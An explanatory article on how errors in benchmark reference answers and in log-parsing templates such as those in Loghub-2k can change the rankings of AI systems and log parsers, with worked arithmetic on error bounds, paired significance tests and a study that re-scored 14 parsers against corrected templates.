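# How errors in benchmark labels and log templates change the rankings of AI systems, and how corrected benchmarks are checked

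## Benchmarks, reference answers and log templates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An item can be an exam question, a photograph to classify, a request to turn into a database query, or a line from a computer's log. For nearly every item, someone has decided the correct response in advance, and this is called the reference answer. In classification data, where the answer is one category from a fixed list, the reference answer is usually called a label.

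All systems are tested on the same items, so if the reference answers are right, a difference in score should come from a difference between the systems. When a reference answer is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point, and a system that gives the same wrong answer gains it. Enough of these errors can change which system ranks first.

### From outputs to a ranking

Scoring usually starts by marking each item 1 if the system got it right and 0 if it didn't. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) write the mark of system i on item j as xᵢⱼ. The system's score on a benchmark of n items is the sum Sᵢ = xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢₙ. Dividing by n gives the share of items the system got right, and sorting the systems by that share gives the ranking.

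Language models may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so some studies average scores over several attempts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mostly scores a model by its average over four. The study is an audit, meaning a systematic check of a benchmark's items, reference answers and scoring code for errors. The scoring code checks whether an output matches the reference answer. Comparing two characters is enough for a multiple-choice letter, but a formula requires either rules that recognise equivalent expressions or a second language model as judge.

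The people who supply reference answers vary widely in expertise. Minimally trained crowd workers supplied most of the labels for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to test image recognition. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a photograph's label typically comes from the search query that retrieved it rather than from what the picture shows. Of the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, three consist mainly of existing exercises and exam questions, or questions of similar difficulty, and the other three of original questions by specialists.

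### How a reference answer can fail

One ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge is wrongly labelled "pier". Another is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. Even a plain error like this can take some investigation to confirm. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

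A correct label can also cause good answers to be marked wrong. In a photograph labelled "computer mouse", Volkov and colleagues also found a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other objects from the 1,000 classes. A system that answers "computer keyboard" gets zero, even though the photograph contains one. Replacing the label with another would not fix this, because the rule allows only one right answer per photograph.

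Some reference answers go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country has the largest population. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the answer, although India has since overtaken it. On this question, a model with outdated knowledge therefore scores higher than one with current knowledge.

In other cases the question itself is at fault. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a check of the expert-written question set Humanity's Last Exam, separates defects in the problem from defects in the answer. A problem is defective if its statement is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified, and an answer is defective if it is wrong, incomplete, too vague to verify, or garbled in its notation or units. Replacing the reference answer can correct a wrong answer but cannot fix a question that lacks a necessary assumption.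 Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a fault of the benchmark only if the intended answer depends on it and readers cannot infer it from the wording.

The scoring code can be wrong even when the question and the reference answer are right. A problem in the physics benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension T in a rope around three identical balls with a fourth resting on top, each of weight P. A model answered T = P/(3√6), and the reference answer is T = (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer, but the scoring code scored the model's answer zero. Truong and colleagues note that faults in grading take more work to detect than faults in questions, because the reviewer has to read the systems' outputs as well as the question and reference answer.

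Strictly speaking, a label error is a reference answer that is wrong for its item, whatever form the answer takes. The bridge, the snake and the population question are examples, but the rope problem is not, even though it distorts a score in the same way.

### Log parsing

For computer logs, the right answer often exists in a line of source code that the person writing the reference could not see. A program produces its log by executing logging statements, which developers place in the code. *Guidelines for Assessing the Accuracy of Log Message Template Identification Techniques* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example `log("retry " + counter)`, which prints "retry 1" when the variable `counter` equals 1. A message's template is its fixed text with a placeholder for each variable value. Here "retry" is fixed text and "1" is a variable value, so the template is `retry <*>`.

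A log parser is a program that recovers this division from the messages alone. Given "retry 1", it should return the template `retry <*>` and the value 1. *Tools and Benchmarks for Automated Log Parsing* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2018) gives a longer, real message from a distributed file system. Its template is `Received block <*> of size <*> from /<*>`, and its three values are a block identifier, a number and a network address. Software that searches logs for anomalies or the causes of failures generally needs its input in this structured form.

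Anyone with the source code could get the templates from the logging statements, but often nobody outside the developing company has the code, because the system contains third-party components or security rules keep the code closed. Zhu and colleagues point out that even with access, it takes considerable effort to build a tool that extracts templates from code in several programming languages, and that developers may change thousands of logging statements a month. So researchers have built parsers that infer templates from patterns in the messages. SLCT, from 2003, finds words that occur frequently. Drain, from 2017, sorts messages through a tree of fixed depth, groups similar ones, and derives a template from each group. More recent parsers use language models.

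To grade a parser, researchers need a reference template for every message. Because they also lack the source code, they usually write the templates by hand after reading the messages.

### Loghub and its templates

Researchers test most log parsers on Loghub, a 77 GB collection of logs from distributed systems, supercomputers, operating systems, mobile devices, servers and desktop software (He, He and colleagues, 2020, *Loghub*). Some are production logs that earlier studies had released. He and colleagues collected others from their own machines, including a week of messages from a personal MacBook. They describe five of their 17 datasets as "labeled", but those labels mark anomalies such as failures and alerts, not log templates.

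The templates come from Zhu and colleagues, who drew 2,000 messages at random from each of 16 logs and labelled them by hand. These 32,000 messages, usually called Loghub-2k, have 1,363 reference templates in total, with the number per log ranging from 6 for the Apache web server to 341 for the Mac.

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise the labelling for following no rigorous, standardised procedure, which leaves room for errors and inconsistencies. Their own collection, Loghub-2.0, covers 14 of the logs, with an average of 3.6 million messages each. Three doctoral students and two engineers independently wrote templates for groups of similar messages. A program then matched every message to a template, and the five annotators settled their differences by discussion. On average, all five had written the identical template in 92.6%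 of cases. The older samples are still in use. *DeepParse* (2026), which presents a new parser, tests it on a version of Loghub-2k that Khan and colleagues had corrected.

Some log messages have more than one defensible template, so more careful labelling does not remove every doubt. Dai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LPB-Gen*, give the example "Block not found: blk_12". One annotator may write `Block not found: blk_<*>`, which follows the logging statement. Another may write `Block not found: <*>`, treating all of "blk_12" as the block's name.

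*KELP* (2026) raises a different objection, that matching a reference template can require outside knowledge. In a Linux message from Loghub, the reference template has a placeholder for "uid=0". A person familiar with Linux expects a user identifier to vary, but a parser that uses only the distribution of words in the log may find no evidence that it does, and is marked wrong. Whether that is unfair depends on what one wants from a parser. An engineer would probably want the identifier treated as a variable, but then the benchmark tests background knowledge as well as pattern-finding.

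### Measures of a log parser

Grouping accuracy (GA) is the share of log messages that end up in exactly the same group as in the reference, where a group is the set of all messages with the same template. The rule is strict. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with three messages, the first of one type and the other two of a second type. A parser that gives each message its own template scores 1/3, because it has separated two messages that belong together. The wording of the templates plays no part. (In that paper the measure goes by the name "parsing accuracy", which later authors use for something else.)

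*Logram* (2020), which presents a parser of the same name, argues that GA does not check whether a parser has distinguished fixed text from variable values. The paper counts a message as correct only if the parser has identified all of its fixed text and all of its variable values. This is parsing accuracy (PA) as the term is now used, the share of messages whose template exactly matches the reference template.

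GA and PA both count messages, so frequent messages dominate them. In an example from Jiang, Li and colleagues, 1% of the templates account for 95% of a log's messages, and a parser that handles only those templates correctly scores 0.95. A log can be this skewed when a system reports every few seconds that it is still running. The templates the parser gets wrong may include the rare error messages that an engineer most wants to see.

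Khan and colleagues therefore count distinct templates. A parser's template is correct if all the messages assigned to it share one reference template and it matches that reference template token by token. Precision of template accuracy (PTA) is the number of correct templates divided by the number of templates the parser produced. Recall of template accuracy (RTA) divides the same number by the number of reference templates. Their harmonic mean, 2 × PTA × RTA / (PTA + RTA), is FTA.

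Jiang, Li and colleagues added a corresponding measure for grouping, FGA. A template is correct if its set of messages exactly matches a set in the reference, regardless of the template's text. Dividing the number of correct templates by the same two totals gives precision and recall, and FGA is again their harmonic mean.

### Six messages, two parsers

A small example from Khan and colleagues shows how far these measures can disagree. Two parsers, A and B, process six messages that have five reference templates.

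| Message | Reference template | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| retry 1 | `retry <*>` | `retry <*>` | `retry 1` |
| retry 2 | `retry <*>` | `retry <*>` | `retry 2` |
| x is 3.5 | `x is <*>` | `x is <*>.<*>` | `x is <*>` |
| tot 4 MB | `tot <*> MB` | `<*> <*> MB` | `<*> <*> MB` |
| usd 1 MB | `usd <*> MB` | `<*> <*> MB` | `<*> <*> MB` |
| adr=0xff | `adr=<*>` | `<*>=0xff` | `adr=<*>` |

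In grouping, parser A puts the two "retry" messages together, as the reference does, and correctly leaves "x is 3.5" and "adr=0xff" each in a group of its own. It wrongly merges the two messages that end in "MB". Four of the six messages are in the right group, so its GA is 0.67. Parser B also merges the "MB" messages, and it splits the "retry" messages. Only "x is 3.5" and "adr=0xff" are in the right group, so its GA is 0.33.

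The parsers tie on PA, each scoring 2/6, or 0.33. Parser A produces the exact template only for the two "retry" messages. It splits 3.5 at the decimal point, and in the last message it marks the variable as fixed text and the fixed text as a variable. Parser B produces the exact template only for "x is 3.5" and "adr=0xff".

Parser B scores higher than Parser A when templates are counted. Parser A produced four distinct templates, of which only `retry <*>` is correct, so its PTA is 1/4. Parser B produced five, of which two are correct, so its PTA is 2/5. The values in the remaining rows come from applying the definitions of FTA and FGA to the same messages.

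| Measure | Parser A | Parser B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |
| FGA | 0.67 | 0.40 | A |
| PA | 0.33 | 0.33 | tie |
| PTA | 0.25 | 0.40 | B |
| RTA | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| FTA | 0.22 | 0.40 | B |

Neither parser is better in general. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the measure based on how the parsed logs will be used. If a tool only follows the sequence of events, GA is enough. If it also uses the variable values, PA is suitable when frequent messages matter more, and PTA and RTA are suitable otherwise.

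### What one wrong template does

Khan and colleagues use the statement `log.info("status is " + var)` to show how an annotator can write a wrong template. Without the source code, an annotator who sees the message "status is false" can mistake "false" for fixed text and write the template `status is false`. The correct template is `status is <*>`. They found a real case in the logs of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. The reference template was `nodeBlacklistingEnabled:true`, but "true" was the value of a variable in the source code.

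Under PA, this error causes a parser that correctly returns `status is <*>` to be scored wrong on every such message, while a parser that copies "false" into its template is scored right. GA usually stays the same, because the messages that read "status is false" form one group under either template. But if the sample also contains "status is true" and the annotator has written a second template for it, the reference splits one group in two, and a parser that correctly keeps the messages together is scored wrong on all of them under GA as well.

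In the six-message example, one wrong template can reverse the parsers' order on PTA. If the annotator had written `adr=0xff` as the reference for the last message, both GA scores would stay the same. On PA, parser B would drop to 1/6, turning the tie into a lead for A. On PTA, B would drop from 0.40 to 0.20, below A's 0.25. Real benchmarks have far more templates, so one error will rarely have this much effect. Khan and colleagues wrote rules that replace suspicious fixed values like this one with placeholders, and compared parsers on the templates before and after these corrections.

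### Comparing the original with the corrected version

The original version of a benchmark is the one its makers first published. The corrected version has the same items, but some of the reference answers have been changed. Each version produces a ranking of AI systems, and a rank correlation is the usual measure of how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when the rankings agree fully, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks.

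The coefficient can be high even when the top-ranked system changes. If the first and second of 14 parsers swap places and the rest keep theirs, Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 0.996. Readers who want to know which system ranks first therefore also need to check the top of the table.

One of the two ways to get the second ranking is re-scoring, which means grading existing outputs against the corrected reference answers. It takes little work, and it isolates the effect of the correction because nothing else changes. It works whenever the items stay the same, as when log messages are given new templates. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (2025) does this most extensively, with five versions of the reference templates for the same logs, including the uncorrected original, so a single parser's output can receive five different scores.

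Re-running, or having the systems answer again, is necessary when a correction changes the question or task. In two of their physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues repaired questions where they could, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition. A model's answer to the old wording does not fairly show how it would answer the new one. But re-running brings chance into the comparison, because a model may answer even an unchanged question differently the second time. Ansari and colleagues also dropped questions they could not repair, so their scores before and after correction do not always refer to the same set of questions.

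The old outputs of most log parsers can be re-scored against corrected templates, but this can be misleading for parsers that learn from labelled examples. If those examples come from the benchmark's own templates, correcting the templates changes what the parser learns as well as how it is graded, so its old outputs don't show what it would do with corrected examples.

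## The arithmetic of when wrong labels change a ranking

Correcting a benchmark's labels changes a system's marks only on the items that had a wrong label. The change in its score depends on how many of these items there are and how the system answered them.

Let e be the share of mislabelled items. On those items, let m be the share where the system reproduces the wrong label and q the share where it gives the right answer. Any other answer earns nothing before or after correction, so m + q is at most 1. If the system also gets a share c of the correctly labelled items right, its two scores are:

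- published score = (1 − e)c + em
- corrected score = (1 − e)c + eq

The first term is the same in both scores, so the published score minus the corrected score is e(m − q). Label errors therefore raise a system's published score if it reproduces the wrong labels more often than it gets those items right. Researchers can measure both shares once they know which labels are wrong, as *AlleNoise* (2024) does for a text-classification benchmark with naturally occurring errors.

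### The 2e bound

Correcting the labels changes the gap between two systems by e times the difference between their values of m − q. Each value lies between −1 and 1, so the gap changes by at most 2e. It changes that much only if one system is right on every mislabelled item and the other reproduces every wrong label. A system that leads by more than 2e under either the published or the corrected labels therefore also leads under the other set.

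Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are mislabelled, so e is 0.05.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on correctly labelled items (of 950) | 855 | 845 |
| Right on mislabelled items (of 50) | 40 | 10 |
| Reproduces the wrong label (of 50) | 5 | 35 |
| Gives some other answer (of 50) | 5 | 5 |
| Published score | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Corrected score | 89.5% | 85.5% |

B leads A by 2 points on the published labels and trails it by 4 on the corrected ones. For A, m − q is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the label errors lower its score by 3.5 points. For B, m − q is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the errors raise its score by 2.5 points. Together, these changes shift the gap by 6 points, which is within the 10-point bound.

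The bound is useful even before anyone has corrected a label. If an auditor estimates from a sample that 1% of the labels are wrong, only leads of 2 points or less are in doubt. But the bound is useless when a benchmark has too many errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% and 62.8% of the examples checked in two benchmarks. At those rates 2e is more than 100 points, which is larger than any possible lead.

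For log parsers, e must be calculated in the same unit as the accuracy measure. PA counts messages, so one wrong template that covers a fifth of the messages makes e equal to 0.2, even if all the other templates are right. For GA, e is the share of messages whose reference group changes when the labels are corrected, which can include messages whose own templates were right. The formula is not exact for FTA, because a correction can change the number of reference templates that FTA divides by.

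### Random errors

In the example, the wrong labels reversed the ranking because B reproduced far more of them than A did. Random errors don't favour one system in this way. Suppose there are K classes and, whatever the item, its label has probability e of being changed to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely.

A system with true accuracy a can then earn a mark in two ways. It can be right on an item whose label is intact, which has probability a(1 − e). Or it can be wrong on an item whose label has turned into exactly its wrong answer, which has probability (1 − a)e/(K − 1). Adding the two and collecting the terms in a gives:

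expected published score = e/(K − 1) + a × (1 − eK/(K − 1))

The first part is the same for every system. The second part rises with a when e is below (K − 1)/K, so below that threshold the more accurate system has the higher expected score. The threshold is 50% for two classes and 99.9% for 1,000. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the same threshold for the right class to remain the most likely label for each item, which is a closely related property.

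Random errors shrink the lead. If the 50 errors in the example had been random flips among ten classes, the expected published scores would be 85.1% for A and 81.3% for B, a lead of 3.8 points instead of 4.0. With two classes, the lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives the equivalent relation for error rates, in which the true rate equals the rate on the noisy labels minus e, all divided by 1 − 2e.

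In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove the two-class result for a pair of classifiers, then drop the assumption that label errors are equally common on all items. Items that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap. The better classifier keeps its expected lead if the label error rate on items that only it gets right is no higher than the rate on items that only the worse classifier gets right, and both rates are below 50%.

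A reversal therefore requires label errors to be concentrated on items that only the better classifier gets right. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 8% of items and the worse one alone on 5%, a true lead of 3 points. If a quarter of the labels in the first group are wrong and none in the second, the better classifier alone is marked right on 6% of items and the worse one alone on 5 + 2 = 7%, so the better one scores 1 point lower. Dorner and Hardt suggest that this could happen if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set. They consider it unusual, because the items the better classifier gets wrong are probably hard ones, on which annotators also make more mistakes.

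Their main theorem shows that, with a large enough fixed budget of labels, collecting one label each for many items identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than taking a majority vote on fewer items. This is a good reason not to worry much about random errors, but it depends on the condition about where the errors fall. If they favour the worse classifier strongly enough to reverse the expected gap, adding items makes the wrong ranking more likely.

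### Systematic errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten image, text and audio datasets and concluded that most of the label errors they confirmed were systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player", and an image classifier may well confuse the same two animals.

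*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) allows for such patterns. In its model, the chance of each wrong label depends on the item's true class, and the right label is still the most common one within every class. Chen, Ye and colleagues prove that under these conditions a classifier that is always right has the highest expected score.

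The theorem does not guarantee that imperfect systems keep their true order. Suppose a benchmark has 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and 40 of the dogs, picked at random, are labelled "cat". System A gets 10 cats wrong and every dog right, so its true score is 95%. System B gets every cat right and 15 dogs wrong, so its true score is 92.5%. On the published labels, A scores 90 + 60 = 150 out of 200, or 75%. B is expected to score 100 on the cats, 51 on the dogs it recognises and 6 on the dogs that both it and the annotator call cats, for a total of 157, or 78.5%. B ranks higher because it makes the same kind of mistake as the annotator, calling dogs cats.

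Systematic errors still don't change the gap between two systems if both have the same m − q, however many errors there are. They can reverse a ranking only if some systems make the same errors more often than others. Northcutt and colleagues found large differences in this on ImageNet when they ranked 34 image classifiers on only the images that reviewers had relabeled. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

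Part of this reversal may come from how the images were chosen. An algorithm working from the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, proposed the new labels, and the set contains only images where reviewers accepted the proposal. That probably favours networks of the same family. In any case these images were just 2.9% of the test set used for the comparison, so they could move a gap by at most 5.8 points, and the ranking on the whole set barely changed. (Northcutt and colleagues also simulated test sets with a larger share of such images, where some pairs of classifiers did change places.)

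Language models that grade other models can produce the same effect. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at tasks, with several sets of labels for whether each attempt succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under the labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. GPT-4o and the judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share some mistakes, though the change of winner alone doesn't show that.

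### The score ceiling

A system that is always right has c = 1, q = 1 and m = 0, so its published score is 1 − e, or 95% when 5% of the labels are wrong. Any system that scores higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. In the 1,000-item example, a system with a published score of 97% received at least 20 marks for wrong answers, yet it scores 2 points higher than a system that makes no mistakes.

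Label errors matter more as scores approach the ceiling because the correctly labelled items separate the systems less. If two systems each get at least 99% of the 950 correctly labelled items right, their scores on those items can differ by at most 9 marks. Their scores on the 50 mislabelled items can still differ by up to 50 marks, and the system that matches more of the wrong labels scores higher on them.

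As a system's score rises, wrong labels can make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, they can explain at most 5 of the 40 points missing from a published score of 60%, but as many as 5 of the 6 missing from a score of 94%. At 94%, trying to gain the last 6 points largely means trying to match the annotators' mistakes.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Rankings also change by chance, because a benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n items as √(s(1 − s)/n). B's published score of 88.0% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.0 point. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 86.0% to 90.0%. This method relies on an approximation that needs many items, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in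 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it gives intervals that are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

If A and B had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 1.5 points, and B's 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. But they answered the same questions, and systems tend to do badly on the same ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference in their marks on each item.

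McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong marks. It uses only the items where exactly one system is marked right. Suppose that, on the published labels, only B is marked right on 60 items and only A on 40, which fits the totals in the table. The test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum, giving 20/√100 = 2.0. Values above 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level, so B's lead is just significant.

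Yet A is the better system. If A was right on all 30 items where only B reproduced the wrong label, the corrected counts are 70 for A and 30 for B, and the test gives 4.0 in A's favour. A significance test assumes the labels are correct, so it can confirm a lead that comes entirely from label errors. A larger benchmark with the same kinds of error would make that lead more statistically significant.

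The same method can test the effect of a correction. For each item, the change is A's mark minus B's on the corrected labels, less the same difference on the published labels. This change is 2 on those 30 items and 0 on all others. Its average is 6 points with a standard error of 1.1, so a shift this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which items were sampled. The shift on these 1,000 items is an exact count and needs no test. The standard error matters for claims that the same labelling process would also favour B on new items.

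Re-running the systems adds random variation between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several attempts reduces it. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four attempts halves the variance of a score. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a gap between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

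### How often near-ties swap

Wang also offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of the gap between two systems is about as large as the standard error of one system's score. On 1,000 items with scores near 88%, that is about 1 point. If the better system's true lead is also 1 point, it will score lower than the other system on about 16% of new 1,000-item samples. That share is 31% if the true lead is half a point and 2% if it is 2 points.

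Many leads on public leaderboards are this small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items a benchmark would need for a paired test to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions, was too small to detect 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in its top ten at that rate. By the same formula, detecting B's published lead in the example would require about 1,950 items. Across 40 pairs of models from another leaderboard, the median requirement was 2.15 times smaller with the paired formula than with an unpaired one.

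Agent benchmarks have far fewer items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a snapshot of its 173 entries, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%. They ranked the entries again on each of 5,000 random draws of 268 tasks. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. These figures probably overstate how unstable a ranking on all 500 tasks would be, because each draw was smaller. But Huang compared the benchmark's top ten in pairs using all the tasks, and found no clear winner in 39 of the 45 pairs, because the gap was either small enough to be due to chance or smaller than 2 points.

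Picking the highest score also favours entries that were lucky with the tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. If a correction swaps two entries whose scores are that close, the swap is weak evidence about the labels unless a paired test shows a shift beyond chance.

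All these calculations understate uncertainty when items come in related groups. Miller found that for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, accounting for this grouping makes the standard error three times as large. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also found that results on MMLU, an older exam, vary more between subjects than between prompt wordings.

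Log messages are an extreme case because a parser usually treats all messages from one logging statement alike. The 2,000 Apache messages in Loghub-2k have only six templates, so for evaluating parsers they are much closer to six independent items than to 2,000. Correcting one template can change a parser's score on such a log by many points.

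## Scoring the same log parsers against corrected templates

Khan and colleagues measured how template corrections change a ranking by scoring 14 log parsers against the original Loghub-2k templates and then against corrected ones, keeping everything else the same. The 16 samples of 2,000 messages, the 1,363 reference templates, and 13 of the parsers with their parameter settings came from Zhu and colleagues. The fourteenth parser was Logram, run with the settings its developers suggest. The GA scores were identical to those from Zhu and colleagues' own code, which is good evidence that the parsers were set up the same way.

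Two of the parsers, LKE and MoLFI, involve randomness, so Khan and colleagues ran each of them 30 times and averaged the results. Another parser, IPLoM, didn't finish the Android log within the 24-hour limit and has no score for it.

### The eight correction rules

Khan and colleagues did not have the source code for most of these systems, so they checked the reference templates by looking for fixed text that a developer was unlikely to have typed into a logging statement. One example was the value "true" in the Hadoop template `nodeBlacklistingEnabled:true`, which they confirmed in the source code.

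They turned what they found into eight rules that a program can apply automatically. In the first example below, ␣ stands for a space.

| Rule | Before | After | Templates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double spaces | `Input:␣␣<*>` | `Input:␣<*>` | 61 |
| Digits | `euid=0` | `euid=<*>` | 23 |
| True/false values | `cancel=false` | `cancel=<*>` | 82 |
| File paths | `/lib/tmp started` | `<*> started` | 47 |
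| User-defined strings | `status=idle` | `status=<*>` | 44 |
| Mixed tokens | `python v<*>` | `python <*>` | 28 |
| Consecutive variables | `value=<*><*>` | `value=<*>` | 13 |
| Dot-separated variables | `<*>.<*> seconds` | `<*> seconds` | 316 |

The rule for user-defined strings needs a list written by hand, because the same word can be fixed text in one program and a variable value in another. A developer might type "system status is idle" in full, or print "status=" followed by a variable that holds "idle". For Loghub-2k, Khan and colleagues listed "null", "root" and "admin".

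The counts add up to 614, but some templates fell under more than one rule. On average, the rules changed 28.5% of the templates, but the share varied widely between logs. The Mac log accounts for 167 of the 316 dot-separated cases, and Android for 63 of the 82 true/false cases. No rule changed any templates in the Spark, Apache or Proxifier logs, so the corrections could not affect scores on those three.

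Khan and colleagues call all the changed templates incorrect, which seems too strong for many of them. Of the 614 changes, 418 came from the rules for double spaces, mixed tokens, consecutive variables and dot-separated variables, and these mostly concern notation. For example, `<*>.<*> seconds` and `<*> seconds` both treat the duration as variable and differ only in whether a decimal number is written as one placeholder or two. Such differences still affect scores because PA and the template measures require an exact match. The other 196 changes replaced fixed text with a placeholder, as in the Hadoop example.

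### Parsing accuracy before and after

SLCT led the original PA ranking with 0.30, followed by Drain with 0.29. On the corrected templates, SLCT fell to 0.27 while Drain rose to 0.34 and took first place. The table lists all 14 parsers in their original order, and d is the difference between a parser's two ranks. Parsers with equal rounded scores are ranked in the published order.

| Parser | PA, original | PA, corrected | Rank, original | Rank, corrected | d² |
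|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCT | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Drain | 0.29 | 0.34 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AEL | 0.26 | 0.28 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| LogMine | 0.20 | 0.23 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| LFA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Logram | 0.19 | 0.17 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| IPLoM | 0.19 | 0.19 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Spell | 0.18 | 0.20 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| LenMa | 0.18 | 0.16 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| LogCluster | 0.15 | 0.13 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| SHISO | 0.13 | 0.11 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
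| LogSig | 0.13 | 0.11 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| MoLFI | 0.09 | 0.09 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| LKE | 0.08 | 0.09 | 14 | 13 | 1 |

Each log has 2,000 messages, so average PA is also the share of all 32,000 messages that a parser gets right. Drain's 5-point rise is a net gain of about 1,600 correctly parsed messages, and SLCT's 3-point fall is a net loss of about 1,000. Khan and colleagues explain that Drain produced more templates identical to the corrected references, while SLCT produced more that matched the slightly wrong originals.

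They don't trace this to particular rules. One possible reason is that SLCT treats frequent words as fixed text, so it would make the same mistake as the annotators when a variable never changes within a sample.

SLCT's original lead was only 1 point, so the correction overturned a near-tie. Drain's lead on the corrected templates is more convincing. Khan and colleagues compared parsers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to the difference between two parsers' scores on each log. On the original templates, Drain was significantly better than every other parser on only one of the four measures, GA. Its p-values against AEL, the runner-up on both template measures, were 0.15 for PTA and 0.07 for RTA, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the corrected templates, Drain was significantly better than every other parser on all four measures.

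Khan and colleagues also tested whether the corrections changed the scores themselves, and found no significant difference on any measure. This is weak evidence that the corrections don't matter, because the researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the scores before and after correction as unrelated samples. The scores are paired, since each parser is run on the same logs both times.

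Scores vary a lot between logs here, so a small, consistent change, such as 5 points, is easy to miss if the pairing is ignored. When Beck and colleagues ran Drain on the corrected templates for their review, *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), its PA ranged from 0.02 on OpenStack to 0.79 on Zookeeper.

### Why grouping accuracy changed

GA changed slightly for several parsers because some corrections make two reference templates identical, which merges their groups. For example, the true/false rule would turn both `cancel=false` and `cancel=true` into `cancel=<*>`. According to *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models for Log Parsing* (2024), the corrections reduced the number of distinct templates from 1,363 to 1,354.

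Most GA scores rose or fell by 0.01 or less. Drain fell from 0.87 to 0.86, and AEL rose from 0.79 to 0.80. The exception is LKE, which rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Khan and colleagues do not explain this increase. Random variation between runs may have contributed, although they averaged the results of 30 runs.

A merged template may be correct but less useful. Khan's (2023) thesis, *On Log Parsing and Log-Based Anomaly Detection*, requires that parsing logs for an anomaly detector never make a normal log identical to an abnormal one. Suppose a failed run differs from a successful one only in a message that ends in "false" instead of "true". A detector that follows the sequence of templates can tell the runs apart if the two messages have separate templates, but if a single corrected template covers both, the detector must also read the variable values.

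### Why most scores changed so little

Khan and colleagues were surprised that changing more than a quarter of the templates had so little effect on the scores. They found that many of the parsers' templates were so far from the reference templates that they were wrong both before and after the correction. Even Drain, the best parser on PTA, got about 73% of its templates wrong before correction, and LogSig, the worst, got 92% wrong.

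In the notation of the previous section, a parser that rarely matches either the old or the new template has m and q close to zero, so its score barely changes no matter how large e is.

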